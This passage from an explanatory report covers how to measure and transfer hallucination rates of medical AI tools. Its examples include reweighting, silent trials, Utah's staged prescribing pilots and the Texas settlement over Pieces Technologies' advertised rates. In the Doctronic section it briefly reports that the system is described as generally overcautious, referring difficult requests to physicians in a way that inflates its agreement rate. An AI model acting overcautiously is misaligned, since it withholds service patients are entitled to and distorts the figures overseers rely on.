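The five-part chain covers only the harm that a tool causes. A tool can also prevent harm by catching people's mistakes, so even one that sometimes hallucinates may improve care overall.

Michigan Public describes such a case at Penda. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful only about half the time. One case can't show how often this happens, but if unhelpful advice is easy to dismiss, the tool can be worth having for the occasional serious problem it catches.

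The evidence that imperfect tools can improve documents is stronger. Six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital wrote discharge notes for 50 cases themselves and later edited AI drafts for the same cases. Independent raters scored the edited drafts higher than the physicians' own notes for both correctness (4.38 versus 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 versus 4.03), according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians' editing removed some useful information.

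The London comparison of discharge summaries also favoured the AI tool, although it was imperfect. According to Imperial College London, doctors would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

The tool may also save money. In the Nairobi trial, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool after adjustment, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software.

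### What incident reports can add

Because serious harm is rare, hospitals need to learn from individual cases as well as from trials. In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network so that health care providers can report AI errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

A good incident report can trace an error from the false sentence to the reader who missed it, the change in treatment and the injury. Reports from many hospitals can also reveal a pattern in errors that each hospital sees only once. They can also cover harm from ignoring a tool, which a count of hallucinations would miss. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the first Penda study and that following the AI alerts might have prevented both deaths.

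You can't calculate a rate from reports alone, because they don't include the number of times people used the tool without an incident. In a hypothetical example, hospital A files 12 reports over 600,000 uses of a summary tool, and hospital B files 3 over 30,000 uses. A has 2 reports per 100,000 uses and B has 10, so A looks safer even though it filed more reports.

Even that comparison is fair only if staff at both hospitals report the same share of incidents.

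The Nigerian study suggests that health workers may report only a very small share of errors. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of cases, but when they left the study, 56% of those who answered the question said that its advice sometimes contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that having to explain each reported error may have put them off. A hospital can count uses from its software logs, but to estimate how many incidents go unreported, it would have to check a random sample of records itself.

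## Study designs and rules that make a rate transferable

A hospital can adjust a published hallucination rate to its own patients, or measure a new rate under conditions closer to actual use. The cheaper methods correct for differences in the queries, and the more expensive ones also show how people respond to the answers.

### Reweighting a published rate

Reweighting costs least because it needs no new answers and no new judges. If a study gives separate error rates for different types of query, a hospital can count how common each type is locally and calculate:

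local rate = sum over all types of (local share × error rate for that type)

Suppose researchers test a prescription checker on 2,000 prescriptions and find that it hallucinates on 20 of them, a rate of 1%. A clinic for older people is thinking of buying the checker, but most of its patients take several drugs.

| Type of prescription | Number in the test | Hallucinations in the test | Share at the clinic |
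|---|---|---|---|
| One or two drugs | 1,800 | 9 (0.5%) | 30% |
| Three or more drugs | 200 | 11 (5.5%) | 70% |

The clinic should expect a rate of 0.30 × 0.5% + 0.70 × 5.5% = 4.0%, four times the published figure. This estimate is less certain than the published one because it depends mostly on 11 errors in 200 prescriptions. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5% is 2.8% to 9.6%, so the clinic's rate could be about 2% to 7%.

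Reweighting corrects only for the mix of cases. It assumes that the checker does as well on the clinic's three-drug prescriptions as on those in the test, which may be false if the test prescriptions were tidier. It also can't supply an error rate for a type of prescription that the researchers left out. If a tenth of the clinic's prescriptions were of that type, and the other nine-tenths had the 4% rate, the overall rate could be anything from 3.6% to 13.6%.

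### Random samples and silent trials

A random sample of the hospital's own queries avoids both problems, since it has the local wording, gaps and mix of cases. Liu and colleagues sampled real prescriptions this way. At five minutes per answer, two doctors would need 50 hours between them to each judge 300 queries. If they found no dangerous errors, the true rate would likely be below about 1%. The hospital can also sample extra queries of rare but risky types and then reweight the results.

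Old records can still make the task too easy, because they may contain facts that nobody knew when the decision was made. In a silent trial, the system runs on cases as they arrive, but staff do not see its output. The system has to work with unfinished notes and late test results, and the trial can expose technical faults, such as a missing drug code, before they affect a patient. Reviewers can also compare the output with decisions that the AI could not have influenced.

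The Dutch comparison of discharge summaries came close to this design, because doctors there were not yet using Epic's tool routinely. But a silent trial can't show whether staff would notice the system's errors or follow its good advice. It also works poorly for chatbots, because nobody is there to answer their questions.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues, who divided the fall from 95% to 34% in Bean and colleagues' trial into steps, propose a way to decide which of these studies a hospital needs. They sort the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the queries and conversations, so researchers can test them by collecting real queries and conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the answers and what happens to patients, so researchers need behavioural experiments or randomised trials to test them.

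A BenchmarkCard is a form on which a benchmark's designers record these assumptions. They state who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether there is more than one message, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome they measured. A hospital then marks which assumptions hold for its intended use. Raman and colleagues filled in a card for Bean and colleagues' scenarios, taking the intended use to be patients using a chatbot. Four of the five assumptions did not hold, and the fifth, that the information is complete, held only partially.

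The card is the starting point for a staged evaluation:

1. Compare the card with the intended use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real queries.
3. Measure how much performance falls on those data, and improve the model if the fall is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists for each.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

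This order saves money because a system that fails on patients' own wording can be ruled out without a trial. Hospitals can also change how they use a system so that an assumption holds. For example, if patients forget to act on good advice, reminders might bring their decisions closer to what the model recommended.

Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that all this costs too much by saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from actual use. But a few samples are enough to detect only large effects. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83% takes about 100 queries of each kind, while detecting a rise in the hallucination rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100. A hospital that tested 50 and found no significant difference could wrongly conclude that the benchmark's rate applied to its patients. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has validated BenchmarkCards,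 so the cards' effect on hospitals' decisions is unknown.

### Utah's staged release of an acne prescriber

In a staged release, the system treats real patients from the start, and supervisors check its work less as evidence accumulates. Utah began one on October 5, 2026, when the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI system diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and other topical drugs. Patients, who must be at least 18, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles.

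The company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
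| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Given the minimum durations, the third stage can't begin before December 28, 2026.

The agreement target should screen out a poor system but could let a mediocre one pass. The figures in the table assume one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, with at least 95 prescriptions required to match the physicians' judgement.

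| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 97% | 92% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

A system that physicians would disagree with on 7% of patients therefore has a better than one-in-four chance of advancing. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, because a physician who sees a reasonable prescription may approve it without asking what they would have prescribed.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is less informative in the first stage than in the second. In the first stage, physicians will have stopped any dangerous prescriptions they noticed, and with no events in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. In the second stage, the AI's prescriptions go out unchecked, and with no events in 500 patients, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. But topical acne drugs rarely cause serious harm, so an AI that prescribes carelessly might still meet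 the requirement.

The third stage can find common faults but may miss rare ones for a long time. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was seriously wrong, a monthly review of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including a seriously wrong one. Over the nine months that could be left in the pilot, the chance would be 59%. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, though a patient with the wrong diagnosis may not have any side effects.

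In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to measure quite rare errors, but the article doesn't give an error rate or indicate whether the cases came from real patients. Fadul also hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. A low error rate for adults with acne would be little evidence of the rate for younger patients or other conditions.

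According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the relevant professional regulator must approve the targets, and the signed agreements are public. Companies report every month, the office audits the key figures, and a system that misses a target does not advance. The agreements change only state rules, so the US Food and Drug Administration keeps its authority over medical software.

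Utah has already changed the rules of an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Full physician review could originally end after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it can end for a group of medications only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Physicians then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

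The change makes the evidence for each group much stronger. If the original 250 prescriptions had been spread evenly over ten groups, a group with no errors in its 25 could still have had a true error rate as high as 11%. With no errors in 250, the limit is 1.2%. The change also prevents the system from qualifying to renew a riskier drug because it handled easy renewals of a common one.

Early results from that pilot are reassuring but vague. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an update from about three months after launch that lists no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Physicians were still approving every request at that point, so the absence of incidents reflects the system and physicians together. An outside team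 also found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system could exploit, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, reports that the clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is more useful than an agreement rate alone because it allows for cases on which good doctors differ. However, the slides give no numbers, and they describe the system as generally overcautious. If the system refers difficult requests to a physician, the agreement rate on the remaining requests will be higher than it would be on all of them. Utah's agreements treat these referrals as correct, which is sensible for safety, but readers need to know how many there were to interpret the results.

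### Randomised trials and continued sampling

A staged release has no comparison group, so if 2% of patients do badly, it can't show whether they would have done better with a doctor. A randomised trial can, and its results include the effects of errors that staff miss and good advice that they ignore. The Nairobi trials compared clinicians with and without a tool. To find out whether reducing hallucinations protects patients, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to the old or new version of the same tool.

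Such a trial would need very many patients, and the product might no longer exist by the time researchers published the results. A more practical trial could compare how many important errors remain in the signed notes, but it would not measure how often those errors injure patients.

A model's hallucination rate can change after launch. The supplier may update the model, or a new department may start using it for a different kind of patient. Regular random samples can reveal the change if the hospital keeps the same definition of hallucination and the same judge. Detecting a jump from 2% to 10% takes about 130 outputs from before the change and 130 from after it, so a hospital that reads 100 outputs a month would need a little over a month of reading after the change. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 outputs on each side, or 11 months of reading after the change. Hospitals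 can find smaller changes sooner by using a model to screen more outputs, provided that people regularly check its judgments.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

A hospital can reweight or judge a published rate only if the paper gives enough detail. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, the checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, has 24 items, four of them optional. Eleven specialists unanimously agreed on the items after three rounds of discussion.

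Several checklist items address weaknesses common in hallucination studies. Researchers should justify their sample size, have at least two independent experts review the output, and explain why they used any synthetic data to create the reference summaries. If they use a model as a judge, they should give its version and instructions and report how well its judgments agree with people's. They should also report how often hallucinations occur and their clinical impact. Another item covers dividing the data by clinical complexity, which could provide the separate rates needed for reweighting.

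The developers wrote a new checklist because they judged that existing guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, a general guideline for medical studies of language models, did not cover hallucinations in enough detail. The panel disagreed about pilot testing and changed it from a requirement to a recommendation. A study can therefore meet every core item without trying the system in practice, so the checklist does not ensure that a reported rate will transfer.

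Few studies appear to follow reporting guidelines. Guideline developers reviewed 216 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 211 (98%) cited no reporting standard. They rated 192 (89%) at high risk of bias, mainly because the studies gave too little detail about prompts, model versions and evaluation methods. The 98% figure is partly due to timing, since TRIPOD-LLM was new and many of the studies must have come before it. Researchers can also report their methods well without citing a guideline.

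The checklist paper cites another review, which covered 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of those studies tested a system on data from a different institution or population, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Better reporting would make such omissions easier to see but would not supply the missing tests.

### Pieces Technologies and the Texas settlement

Companies that sell medical AI also advertise hallucination rates, and consumer protection law can apply to those claims. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company, announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients. It gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, also written as "<.001". Its chief executive expected the rate to fall below one in a million summaries.

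The claims that led to a legal case were a hundred times stronger. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company live patient data so its software could write summaries for their staff.

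Texas announced a settlement on September 18, 2024. The Attorney General's press release describes the company's figures as "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive to hospitals, but gives no estimate of the true rate.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the terms of the settlement with Pieces. For five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises for its software and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, the risks to patients, and the kinds of data and models behind its products. The agreement sets no maximum error rate.

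Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention the safety of its products. The agreement carries no financial penalty. The company also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

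The disclosure terms are useful because, without a definition, a hospital can't tell what a "severe" rate excludes. At UC Davis, physicians found a hallucination with a high potential for harm in 2.5% of an AI scribe's drafts, which is 2,500 times the limit that Pieces advertised. The products and definitions differ, and some of the gap may come from when the errors were counted. In its 2023 announcement, Pieces attributed its low rate partly to human supervision, so the figure may describe summaries that people had already checked.

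Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, one doctor would need 25,000 hours to read them, and the summaries would have to come from many different patients, since Pieces wrote an average of about 14 per patient. Refuting the claim could take far less work. At the advertised rate, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have a 1% chance of containing any severe errors, so a hospital that found two or three after 83 hours of reading would have good reason to reject the figure.
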